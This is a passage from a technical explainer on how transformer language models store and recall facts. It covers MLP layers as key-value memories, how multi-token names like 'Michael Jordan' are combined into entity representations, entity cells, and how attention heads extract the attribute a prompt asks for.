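|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 | 1 | 1 | basketball 1, Chicago 1 |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | −1 | 0 | nothing |

The neurons for the three swimmers work in the same way. When the text says "Michael Jordan", each of them has a match of 1 and ends at 0, so no swimming gets into the output. Without the bias and the ReLU, the two projections would amount to a single matrix, and "Michael" alone would return half as much basketball as the full name. (Real models seem to spread the recognition of a name over several layers.)

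For any number of neurons, and leaving out the biases, the layer computes

MLP(**x**) = *f*(**x**·**k**₁) **v**₁ + *f*(**x**·**k**₂) **v**₂ + …

where **x** is the layer's input, *f* is the non-linear function, **k**₁ is the set of up-projection weights that lead into the first neuron, and **v**₁ is the set of down-projection weights that lead out of it. Without *f*, this is the formula for the linear associative memory. With *f*, each pair needs a neuron of its own, because the layer has to compute every match separately before it can discard the weak ones. On this count GPT-3, with 49,152 neurons in each of its 96 MLP layers, has about 4.7 million key-value pairs.

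Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) popularized this description of MLP layers in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They observed that the formula is almost identical to that of the neural memories that engineers had designed for storage, except that those memories scale the coefficients to add up to 1, so a strong match reduces the weight of all the others. MLP layers don't do this, so any number of neurons can be fully active at once. These layers also contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights, or roughly 116 billion in GPT-3.

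### What researchers found in the keys and values

The formula applies to every MLP layer, even one with random weights, so it cannot show by itself that trained layers store anything recognisable. To test whether they do, Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, ten from each layer. For each key, they found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that matched it most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25.

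The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, most patterns were superficial, such as text that ends with the word "substitutes". Patterns of meaning were more common in the upper layers, where one key responded to text about television programmes regardless of the last word. These results support the idea that keys detect patterns, but they are weak evidence that each key detects a single thing. The training text has over 100 million tokens, so the top 25 matches are a tiny and extreme sample of what activates a key. And the keys the paper describes respond to phrases and topics, not to particular people.

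The evidence on values was weaker. The researchers applied the model's unembedding to each value, as if it were the last layer's output, to get a ranking of tokens. If a key and its value belong together, the top token should be the one that came next in the text that best matched the key. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10. The rate rose to only 3.5 per cent in the upper layers, though that is thousands of times better than chance. The clearest cases were stock phrases. One value in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and 92 per cent of the 50 texts that best matched its key continued with that word, as in "owing in large part". The low rate in the early layers may be partly an artefact, since those layers may represent tokens in a way that the unembedding cannot decode.

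A single memory usually did not determine a layer's output. A typical text activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the top token of the layer's output was not the top token of any individual value. Many of the remaining cases were easy predictions such as "the" or "of".

Two years later, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked at the values more closely. When a neuron with coefficient *m* adds its value **v** to the residual stream, the relative probability of each token *w* changes by a factor of

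exp(*m* **v**·**e**_w)

where **e**_w is the direction that the unembedding uses to score *w*. An exponent of 2 makes a token about 7.4 times as likely relative to a token whose exponent is 0, and an exponent of −2 makes it 7.4 times less likely. For positive coefficients, each value therefore has a fixed list of tokens that it favours, and the coefficient only determines how strongly it does so.

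Annotators in this study looked for shared concepts among the 30 tokens that each value favoured most and, as a control, did the same for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, 55 per cent of the values' top tokens belonged to a recognisable concept, compared with 23 per cent for random vectors. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the figures were 37 and 16 per cent. One GPT-2 value favoured "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi". The total outputs of layers were harder to interpret than single values, which suggests that the division into values is not arbitrary.

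Geva and colleagues also found that layers mostly promote tokens and seldom suppress them, although they had conjectured in the earlier study that a layer might veto the leading candidate. When a token lost first place, the ten strongest contributions in that layer gave it an average score close to zero, so it lost because other tokens overtook it. In GPT-2, tokens that took first place and kept it got a strong push from at least one value, with an average maximum score of 8.5, compared with 4.0 for tokens that lost it. In the last few layers, however, some values pushed hard against the leading token.

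An intervention gave more direct evidence that the values affect the output in this way. The team chose ten GPT-2 values that favour harmless words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their coefficients at 3 while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent, although the model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The stored vectors changed the output roughly as their token lists would suggest. But the experiment tested only tone, so it doesn't show whether the values also contain facts about a person.

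### A comparison with sparse autoencoders

These models are small and old by current standards. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, examined newer ones, including Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, in the hope that each direction will represent one feature. Like an MLP layer, it matches the input against keys, sets weak matches to zero and adds values. If the model's own keys and values are just as easy to interpret, there is less reason to train a second network.

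The table gives some results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. In the first test, a language model describes when a feature is active and then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on new text. The second test measures how well a few features can predict a property such as sentiment. The third measures whether removing features can separate two properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession.

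| Test (higher is better) | MLP's own vectors | Only the ten most active | Sparse autoencoder | MLP with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from a description | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Predicting a property of the text | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Separating related properties | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders offer little advantage. That is fair for the first two tests, but the last column makes both methods look less effective. A layer with random weights scores 0.68 on the first test, so the trained layer's 0.71 is closer to random than to the autoencoder's 0.78. The autoencoder did clearly better on the third test, although Ye and colleagues warn that its scores are unstable.

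One of the researchers also inspected 50 features from each method without knowing which method had produced them, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the MLP features and 35 of the autoencoder features. The 2020 study found at least one pattern in every key, but it used a different standard. Its students needed only three similar texts out of 25, while the 2025 inspection required a clear pattern across a feature's ten strongest texts.

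The last comparison used a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. Only 6 per cent of the layer's 9,216 values had a close match in the transcoder, and 41 per cent had no counterpart pointing in even roughly the same direction. Ye and colleagues couldn't determine whether the transcoder had split the layer's values into simpler features or learned features that the layer doesn't use.

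### Where real models depart from the ideal

A layer can work as a key-value memory even if none of its neurons acts as a key by itself. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues built such MLP layers in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* by calculating the weights instead of training them. The first part of the layer turns each key into a short code, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The second part expands the code into a vector close enough to the right value to identify it. The design does not reserve a neuron for each fact. The poor scores of single neurons are therefore evidence against the idealised picture of one neuron per person, but not against the idea that the layer returns stored content.

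Beckmann says he gives each feature its own neuron only to keep the example simple. He thinks the mechanism still works under superposition, where real neurons respond to several things, because the down-projection still maps a direction spread over many neurons to a definite output. The weights then link directions to directions instead of neurons to neurons. That seems right, but recall becomes less exact. After a ReLU no neuron has a negative value, so two patterns of activity can be perpendicular only if they have no active neuron in common. If they share one, each brings back a little of the other's value, just as Jordan's key brought back some swimming.

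Many newer models use SwiGLU, which computes two matches for each neuron, applies a smoothed relative of ReLU to one of them, and multiplies the results. The output is still a weighted sum of values, but the weights can be negative. The same neuron can then add its value for one input and subtract it for another, so a list of favoured tokens describes its effect only when the weight is positive.

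Attention heads can store associations too. A head multiplies what it takes from another position by two matrices, its value and output projections, and adds the result to the residual stream. These matrices can turn an entity into an attribute, as a down-projection does. Beckmann expects most recall to happen in MLP layers, because attention heads have about half as many weights and only some of those are in the value and output projections.

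Dugan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to use one of their hand-built MLP layers. They fixed the value and output projections to pass vectors on unchanged, because training could otherwise have stored facts there. They also removed the residual connections, which would have let information bypass the MLP layer. With these and a few other changes, the transformer reached over 99 per cent accuracy on an artificial recall task. Ordinary language models train without these restrictions, so they can store facts in both the MLP layers and the value and output projections.

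## How a name is turned into an entity

The lookups described so far start from a key for Michael Jordan, but the prompt contains only a token for "Michael" and a token for "Jordan". Adding their vectors gives a poor key, as the interference from the swimmers called Michael showed. The model needs a logical AND of the two tokens, a feature that is active only when both are present.

### Why adding the tokens is not enough

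The third post in the "Fact Finding" series by the Google DeepMind team uses two basketball players to show what a sum can't do. Let *f* be any linear function of the tokens, such as a basketball score that adds points for the first name to points for the surname. Then

*f*(Michael Jordan) + *f*(Tim Duncan) = *f*(Michael Duncan) + *f*(Tim Jordan)

because each side adds up the same four tokens. If the two real players score 1 each, the two mixed-up names also total 2, so at least one of them scores 1 or more. Setting a minimum score doesn't help. Any minimum that lets both players through also lets through at least one of the mixed-up names.

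A ReLU unit can compute the AND for one person, as the Jordan neuron in the previous section did with its bias of −1. With a second unit for Tim Duncan, the scores come out right:

| Name | Jordan unit | Duncan unit | Basketball score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores of the real players now total 2 and those of the mixed-up names total 0, which no linear function could achieve. But one unit couldn't do this for both players. Its input before the ReLU is a linear function of the tokens, so the argument about minimum scores applies to it.

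A layer with a separate unit for every possible pair of tokens would be enormous, since 2,000 name tokens form almost two million pairs. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) defines a "universal AND" circuit, which has one output for each pair of inputs, and describes a single-layer network that emulates it when few inputs are active at once. Names meet this condition because a two-token name activates only two of the 2,000 inputs, and therefore only one pair, so in principle many pairs can share the same neurons.

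### How the tokens reach the same position

An MLP layer can't combine two tokens until both are represented at one position. The second "Fact Finding" post traces how this happens in Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model the Google DeepMind team found that could name the sports of many athletes. From a list of several thousand, they kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 per cent. They set the threshold high to keep out lucky guesses. If they had only required the right answer, random guessing would have let in about a third of the athletes the model didn't know.

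The team worked backwards from the answer. They swapped in activations from an athlete in a different sport, one component at a time, and found a small number of attention heads that push the final prediction towards the right sport. These heads mostly take their information from the last token of the name, so the sport must already be in the vector at "Jordan". To confirm this, the team turned the most important head, in layer 16, into a linear readout and applied it directly at the name. Then they cut away more and more of the model and checked how often the readout still gave the right sport. (Layer numbers start at 0.)

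| What the team left out | Correct sport |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% (by selection) |
| Everything from layer 16 on, with the readout in its place | 98% |
| Also the text before the name, and attention from layer 2 on | up to 94% |
| Also everything after layer 6 | 85% |
| Also MLP layer 1 | 81% |

Pythia evidently retrieves an athlete's sport when it processes the name, even if nothing earlier in the text is about sport. It does, however, need the attention heads in layers 0 and 1. Removing either layer's heads ruined the model's performance, because they carry information about the first name to the position of the surname.

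For two-token names, the team could simplify this first stage to an addition. The model takes a vector for the first name from one table and a vector for the surname from another, then adds them. Because the tables differ, "Duncan" as a first name gives a different vector from "Duncan" as a surname. But a linear readout can recover no more about the athlete's sport from the sum than from the two tokens separately. A stack of five MLP layers, numbered 2 to 6, does the remaining processing. On a filtered set of two-token names, this stack gave the right sport 86 per cent of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing among three sports.

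### The same division of labour in other models

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found a similar arrangement in ordinary words. They split English words that a model normally reads as one token into two fragments, and measured how closely the vector at the second fragment came to match the intact word's vector, where 1 means the same direction. The match was much closer for some splits than others. In Llama 2 7B, it reached 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or".

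The two words end in the same fragment, so any difference between them must come from the first. Busigin and Pinter copied single activations at the second fragment from the successful run into the failed one, and measured how far this moved the result towards the successful word. Across 6,409 such pairs, copying the attention output of layer 1 moved the result 53 per cent of the way. They also tested 6,254 pairs that share their first fragment, such as "folder" and "food". For these pairs, copying the attention output moved the result only 1 per cent of the way, while copying the MLP output of layer 1 moved it 53 per cent. Attention therefore brings in the first fragment, and the MLP layer combines it with the second.

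All twelve models tested showed both stages. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute token position needed five to ten layers, and those that represent positions with the now more common rotary method needed one to five. Words split into more fragments also needed more layers. In Llama 2 7B, a two-fragment word was mostly complete by layer 2 and a six-fragment word by layer 6, with the middle positions passing information from the first fragment to the last.

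These results may not carry over to names. The method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, which rules out most full names, and Busigin and Pinter leave the question open.

They also seem to go too far in ruling out discrete key-value retrieval from memory. Their evidence is that the match with the intact word changed smoothly, with no threshold, when they multiplied the MLP output by factors from 0 to 4. But this scales the layer's output after any key matching has already happened. Adding more or less of a stored vector to the residual stream would also change the total smoothly.

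A model can evidently assemble a name into a vector even when it has stored no facts about the entity named. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) trained a method to regenerate the full text of a multi-token name from a model's internal vectors, and it also worked for entities that were not in the training data.

### Two hypotheses about the lookup

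The Google DeepMind team proposed two ways Pythia's five MLP layers might get from the summed tokens to a sport. In the simpler one, called single-step detokenization, each relevant neuron computes an AND of the name tokens by itself, directly from the sum, and adds every fact the model has stored about that athlete to the residual stream. This version still allows superposition, because a neuron can be used for several athletes and an athlete can depend on several neurons.

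The alternative, hash-and-lookup, adds a step in which the first few layers give each full name a new vector that is nearly perpendicular to those of all other names, including names that share a token with it. Later layers use the new vectors as lookup keys. Programmers use hash functions for much the same purpose, to turn similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated.

This extra step would prevent false matches such as Michael Duncan. A basketball neuron that reads the raw sum can't fire for both real players without also firing for one of the mixed-up names. After hashing, the four names have unrelated vectors, so the neuron's input weights can match the two real players and not the other two names. A layer with random weights would already hash fairly well, since it only has to remove the resemblance between names. All the factual knowledge would then be in the lookup layers.

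The team stated both hypotheses in an extreme form to get clear predictions, and didn't expect either to be exactly true.

### Tests of single-step detokenization

If every important neuron works directly from the tokens, the five layers shouldn't need one another's output. The team cut the connection between each pair of layers by replacing what one passes to the other with an average. Performance fell substantially, especially when they cut connections from layer 2. This result alone is weak evidence against the hypothesis. If layer 2 only doubled the surname's vector for every name, later layers would have adapted to the doubling, and cutting the connection would lower performance even though layer 2 contributed nothing specific to any athlete.

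The simple hypothesis also predicts that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person, because the AND of the name tokens is the same each time. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that Pythia recalls, among them his sport, his league, his shirt number, the year of his NBA draft and his role in the film *Space Jam*. They set the neurons in the five layers to their average values, one at a time, and recorded the effect on all nine answers. The effects on different facts were almost unrelated. Only the draft year and the year he played at the Olympics showed a moderate correlation, perhaps because both answers are years. Other neurons may have compensated for the altered one, which would make the results less clear, but the simple hypothesis doesn't predict compensation either.

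The third test measures how much of an AND a neuron computes. It uses the neuron's average activation for four groups of names, and the team call the result the non-linear excess:

excess = (Michael Jordan) − (other Michaels) − (other Jordans) + (names with neither)

The following table gives the result for three idealised units.

| Unit | Michael Jordan | Other Michaels | Other Jordans | Neither | Excess |
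|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the tokens | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The team applied this to neurons that directly affect the head that reads the sport. For each neuron, they compared the total excess in its output with the part produced by its own non-linear function. If the neuron computes the AND itself, the two should be equal. For the median neuron, only about 23 per cent of the excess came from this function. The rest was already in the neuron's input, so earlier layers must have computed much of the AND.

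The researchers are cautious about relying on this result because the measure is complicated and involved several subjective choices. Some of the neurons may also only amplify a sport that earlier layers have found, and such neurons would fail the test under almost any hypothesis. Even so, all three tests give evidence against single-step detokenization, and it looks clearly false for this model.

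### Tests of hash-and-lookup

The stronger form of hash-and-lookup fails too, because the supposed hashing layers already group athletes by sport. A pure hash has no structure relating one basketball player to another, so a linear probe trained on some athletes should do no better than chance on the rest until the lookup layers begin. When the team trained probes on 80 per cent of the names and tested them on the other 20 per cent, accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5.

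A pure hash should also treat all names alike. The team combined every single-token first name in their set with every single-token surname, which gave a mix of real athletes' names and names the model had probably never seen. But the MLP layers had larger outputs for the real athletes' names.

One prediction held up when the team measured how badly the equation with Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan fails inside the model, on a scale from 0 (it holds exactly) to 100 per cent (the linear structure is completely gone). The figure was 60 to 70 per cent for most of the MLP outputs. For the residual stream, it rose from about 30 per cent after layer 2 to 50 per cent after layer 6. The layers therefore do separate names that share tokens, but this result doesn't favour hashing in particular, since any set of neurons that computes ANDs would have the same effect.

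The team also found a single neuron, number 6045 in layer 5, that looks like part of a lookup. It responds to baseball players, and is more active for a random baseball player than for a random other athlete about 89 per cent of the time. Fixing its activation at its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which means the typical probability the model assigned to the right answer fell from about 85 per cent to about 75.

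This neuron amplifies baseball information already in the residual stream, because its input and output weights point in partly the same direction. Amplification isn't its only function, because it still separated the two groups 83 per cent of the time after the team removed the relevant directions from its input weights. The neuron also isn't specific to baseball, since on Wikipedia text it responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

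One experiment proves little about whether the neuron recognises athletes individually, though the team at first thought it showed this. They took each athlete's vector and removed every component it shared with the roughly 1,500 others. The neuron still did somewhat better than chance, at about 60 per cent. But if each vector is a common baseball direction plus a lot of noise, 1,500 noisy examples don't determine that direction exactly, and some of it remains after the subtraction.

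A weaker hypothesis remains, in which early layers mostly separate names but also begin to sort them by sport, and later layers strengthen the result. The evidence is broadly consistent with this hypothesis, but the team admit that it is hard to falsify.

### Names as multi-token embeddings

The team concluded that early layers act as a "multi-token embedding". The model first looks up each token's vector in a table. By about layer 6, it has in effect done the same for the whole name, so the position of "Jordan" holds a vector from which later layers can read basketball and other attributes along fixed directions. The team recommend studying what these vectors represent and how later layers use them, while treating the layers that produce them as a lookup table, without trying to explain them further. Their reason, as with pure memorisation earlier, is that the task may have no meaningful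 intermediate steps.

The readout and ablation results support the first half of this conclusion well, since they show where the sport appears and how little else the model needs. The second half is more of a considered guess. The team spent six or seven person-months on the project without finding a tidy mechanism, but they had only 1,500 facts to explain about 50,000 neurons, which the model surely uses for many other things too. Athletes' sports are also just one kind of fact, and the team expected that more complex kinds of recall might work differently.

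A table of names also has trouble when two people share a name. Michael Jordan, for example, is both a basketball player and a well-known computer scientist. The team guess that a model either ignores the less famous man or retrieves a mixture of facts about both, which later context sorts out. When the model processes a name, it can't use the words that come after it. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) gets around this by giving the model the whole sentence twice and taking the vector from the second mention of the name, when the model has already read the full sentence once.

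### Entity cells

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) used a different search in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* and found something much closer to one neuron per entity. They were looking for what they call entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical neuron that responds to one particular person. They studied 200 popular entities, including people, places and films, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

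To find a candidate for Donald Trump, they gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They expressed each activation relative to the neuron's average and spread over 399 unrelated prompts, and then ranked the neurons by

score = (mean activation)² / (standard deviation across the prompts)

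which favours neurons that respond both strongly and consistently. The top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99 per cent of the entities, although the search covered all 28 layers.

The ranking is fragile because Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity. A neuron with activations of 10.0 and 10.2 scores about 1,020, while one with activations of 20 and 24 scores 242. The first neuron ranks higher because its two values happen to be close, even though the second responds about twice as strongly. Interventions are therefore needed to show that the candidates matter.

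The first intervention suppresses a cell. For Barack Obama, the candidate is neuron 10941 in layer 2. When the researchers multiplied its activation by −3, their measure of how well the model recalled facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123. The score for Trump hardly changed, at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed a test of this kind. Yona and colleagues describe this as evidence that the cell is necessary. But multiplying by −3 removes the cell's contribution to the residual stream and then subtracts three times that contribution, which could block recall even if the model could recall the facts without the cell.

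In the second intervention, the researchers replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the activations at X to the average for all entities, and then switched on a single neuron. They tested 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name in place, and counted a success if the start of a right answer was among the five most probable next tokens. The model succeeded on 63.3 per cent of the questions with the neuron for the missing entity, but on only 1.8 per cent with the average alone or with another entity's neuron. Adding the next four neurons in the ranking barely improved the result.

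The 63.3 per cent figure is probably inflated, because the researchers tried nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and reported the best. A strength of 200 is far outside what the model computes in ordinary use. But choosing among strengths, even extreme ones, wouldn't by itself make one neuron bring out the right spouse, and the gap between 63.3 and 1.8 per cent is large. In at least some cases, a neuron's stored value seems to be enough to start the recall of facts about one entity.

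### What the cells respond to

Yona and colleagues repeated their search with altered names, and the same neuron ranked first for most spellings and phrasings of "Barack Obama". A simple AND of "Barack" and "Obama" would fail on a misspelled name. One neuron also covered both "FBI" and the bureau's full name, and another covered "Paris" in several scripts. They infer that these neurons represent the entity's identity and not a particular string of tokens. If so, earlier layers must map the different spellings to a common direction, and the Obama neuron has only two layers before it.

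Some cells in the full list may respond to the last word of a name rather than to the entity. "Troy" and "Helen of Troy" have the same top neuron, as do "Japan" and "Empire of Japan", and "Madrid" and the football club "Atlético de Madrid". Others clearly don't work that way, since "Mexico" and "New Mexico" have different neurons.

Many of the 200 entities also have one-word names, which avoid the problem of combining tokens. The list includes 48 people, counting gods and characters such as Thor. Of the 16 with one-word names, 11 passed the suppression test, compared with 15 of the 32 with multi-word names. The samples are small, but they suggest that results are weaker for names that require combining tokens.

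Other models gave weaker results still. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, which is what one would expect from a model built on the same weights. Models from other developers had far fewer cells that passed the tests:

| Model | Passed suppression, of 200 | Of these, passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
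| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In these four models, altered versions of a name led to exactly the same neuron only 30 to 50 per cent of the time. Yona and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the training data, but they didn't test this.

Single neurons may also be more useful units of analysis than the Pythia study implied. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. When the model had to find a city's state and then that state's capital, small sets of neurons encoded steps such as the one from city to state. Finding a set of neurons for each step is still a weaker result than finding one neuron for each person.

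Entity cells look rather like the neurons that single-step detokenization predicted, since one cell can affect several facts about the same person. Yona and colleagues didn't test Pythia, however, so their findings don't mean the Google DeepMind team were wrong about it. The Pythia study covered 1,500 athletes, many of them much less famous than Obama, and Yona and colleagues found entity cells more often for popular entities. A model might well have a single neuron for a name that appears constantly in its training text and represent less common names across many neurons. The two methods also measure different things. Fixing a neuron at its average value shows how much the model's output normally depends on it, whereas raising it to many times its usual level shows what effect its stored value can have.

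## How the question selects one attribute

By the middle layers, the vector at "Jordan" contains information about basketball, Chicago, the NBA and much else. The words "plays the sport of" can't have narrowed this down because they come after the name, so the vector would be exactly the same if the prompt continued "played for a team in the city of". The model must therefore select basketball over Chicago at a later position. The position that matters most is the last one, "of", where the model makes its prediction.

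Much of the later research on this choice starts from an account that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. It has three stages:

1. Early MLP layers fill the vector at the last token of the name with many attributes of the entity.
2. Attention heads carry the relation ("plays the sport of") to the final position.
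3. In later layers, attention heads at the final position extract the attribute that fits the relation from the vector at the name.

Filling the name's vector and moving the relation don't depend on each other, so a model can do both in the same layers. The evidence comes from the 48-layer version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights. The tests used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly.

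### What the name's vector contains

Geva and colleagues examined what the vector at the name holds by applying the unembedding to it and taking the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They counted how many of these also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the entity, leaving out common words and very short tokens. This share, called the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent at the last token of the name. It stayed much lower at other positions until the upper layers. The rate for the average of the name's token vectors before any layer was only 4 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J.

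Each entity had around 1,100 matching tokens in a vocabulary of about 50,000, so a random list would score roughly 2 per cent. The measure counts associations whether or not they are true. GPT-J's list for the quarterback Joe Montana includes "football", "NFL" and "Award". GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, has "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

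The attributes came mostly from MLP layers. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at the last token of the name lowered the attributes rate at GPT-2's layer 40 by about 88 per cent. Doing the same to attention layers lowered it by less than 30 per cent.

### Blocking attention

Geva and colleagues also stopped every head at the final position from reading certain words by setting its attention to those words to zero. They did this in a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and moved the window up through the model to see where the block did the most damage.

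Blocking the name lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest drops in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the entity does.

Part of the drop is an artefact, because these models do badly whenever the final position can't attend to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. When the first token was left unblocked, blocking the name caused a drop of at most 40 per cent, and blocking the relation in GPT-J's layers 5 to 20 caused a drop of less than 5 per cent instead of about 20. The two peaks still appeared, in the same order. Blocking a few layers also can't rule out that some information had already passed in other layers.

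Attention seems to move the attribute itself from the name to the final position. The researchers again used the unembedding, this time to decode each attention layer's output at the final position. For 68 per cent of the prompts in GPT-2 and 77 per cent in GPT-J, at least one attention layer had the model's final answer as its top token. The figures for MLP layers were 31 and 41 per cent. In the vector at the name, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the attention heads don't simply pass on whatever is strongest there.

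This extraction needs both the name and the rest of the prompt. In GPT-2, extraction fell from 68 per cent to about 30 when the final position couldn't read the name, and to about 32 when it could read only the name. Extraction also depends on the earlier MLP layers having processed the name. Giving the later heads an early version of the name's vector reduced extraction by up to half.

Some attention heads may store facts themselves. In 30 per cent of the successful extractions in GPT-2 and 39 per cent in GPT-J, one head's value and output projections alone linked a token of the subject's name to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple".

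### One matrix for each relation

A single matrix can pick out one kind of attribute. Suppose the vector at "Jordan" has strength 1 along the basketball direction and strength 1 along the Chicago direction. A matrix that keeps sport directions and removes the rest returns basketball, and another that keeps only city directions returns Chicago. Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether the later layers of a model behave like such a matrix. Their formula for a relation *r* is

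LRE(**s**) = *β***W**ᵣ**s** + **b**ᵣ

where **s** is the vector at the last token of the name in some intermediate layer, **W**ᵣ is a matrix, **b**ᵣ is a constant offset and *β* is a scaling factor. The result should approximate the last layer's vector at the final position, from which the unembedding reads the answer. LRE stands for linear relational embedding, although the offset makes the formula affine, strictly speaking.

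They calculated the matrix from eight examples of the relation, such as eight athletes with their sports, rather than training it. They ran the model on each example and measured how much a tiny change to each entry of **s** changes each entry of the final vector. The average of these eight tables of slopes (Jacobians) is **W**ᵣ. The offset is the average of what remains after subtracting **W**ᵣ**s** from the model's actual output. The slopes were too small to account for the differences between entities, so the formula multiplies them by *β*, which is 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J.

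One test compared the formula's top token with the model's top token for new names. A second test ran the formula backwards to find a change to **s** that should give a different answer, such as guitar instead of trumpet for Miles Davis's instrument, then made that change inside the model. The table gives results for GPT-J.

| Relation | Same top token as the model | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
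| Adjective to superlative | 93% | 97% |
| Country to capital city | 84% | 94% |
| Athlete to sport | 78% | 90% |
| Person to occupation | 41% | 55% |

Agreement exceeded 60 per cent for almost half of the 47 relations. The sport result is less impressive than it looks next to the one for capitals, because a lucky match is more likely with few sports to choose from. The clearest failure was the relation between a company and its chief executive. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method the researchers tried agreed with the model more than 6 per cent of the time. The relations with the lowest agreement generally had names of people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many such names for one layer to represent them all linearly.

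The formula also showed that a model can hold an attribute at the name without outputting it. The researchers gave GPT-J nearly 12,000 misleading prompts, such as one in which the capital of England is twice given as Oslo before the model has to name it. The model's top answer was right 2 per cent of the time. The formula, applied to the last mention of the subject's name ("England" in this example), ranked the true answer first in 54 per cent of cases and in the top three in 71 per cent.

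But this doesn't explain how the words of the question select an attribute. **W**ᵣ summarises everything the later layers do when the prompt asks about sport, and the researchers had to choose the relation before they could calculate **W**ᵣ. Explaining how "plays the sport of" selects the sport requires looking at individual parts of the model.

### Adding up the scores

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) calculated how much each component of a model adds to the score, or logit, of every token. This is possible because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is close to linear. They used 106 prompts covering ten relations and worked mainly with Pythia 2.8B, the model in which the Google DeepMind team had traced athletes' names. For attention heads, they also calculated how much of each head's contribution came from the name and how much came from the relation.

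Some attention heads, called subject heads, take attributes from the name, largely regardless of the question. At least one of them still adds to the score of "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads read "plays the sport of" and raise the scores of many sports, whoever the athlete is. When the researchers swapped the outputs of the five strongest relation heads between prompts about different athletes, performance on the sport prompts didn't fall on average. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the final position behave much like relation heads and raise the scores of many possible answers of the right kind.

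These components can together produce "basketball" even if none of them would do so alone. The following table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Token | Subject head | Relation head | MLP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| football | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| tennis | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Chicago | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If each component acted alone, the subject head would produce "Chicago", the relation head "football" and the MLP "tennis". Only "basketball" gets points from all three. If the prompt required a city instead, the relation head and the MLP would raise the scores of cities, the subject head would still give "Chicago" three points, and "Chicago" would win.

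The model converts scores to probabilities with an exponential, which magnifies differences. If these four tokens were the only options, basketball would get 53 per cent. If every number in the table were also three times as large, basketball would get 91 per cent, so the points that the components give to wrong answers do little harm.

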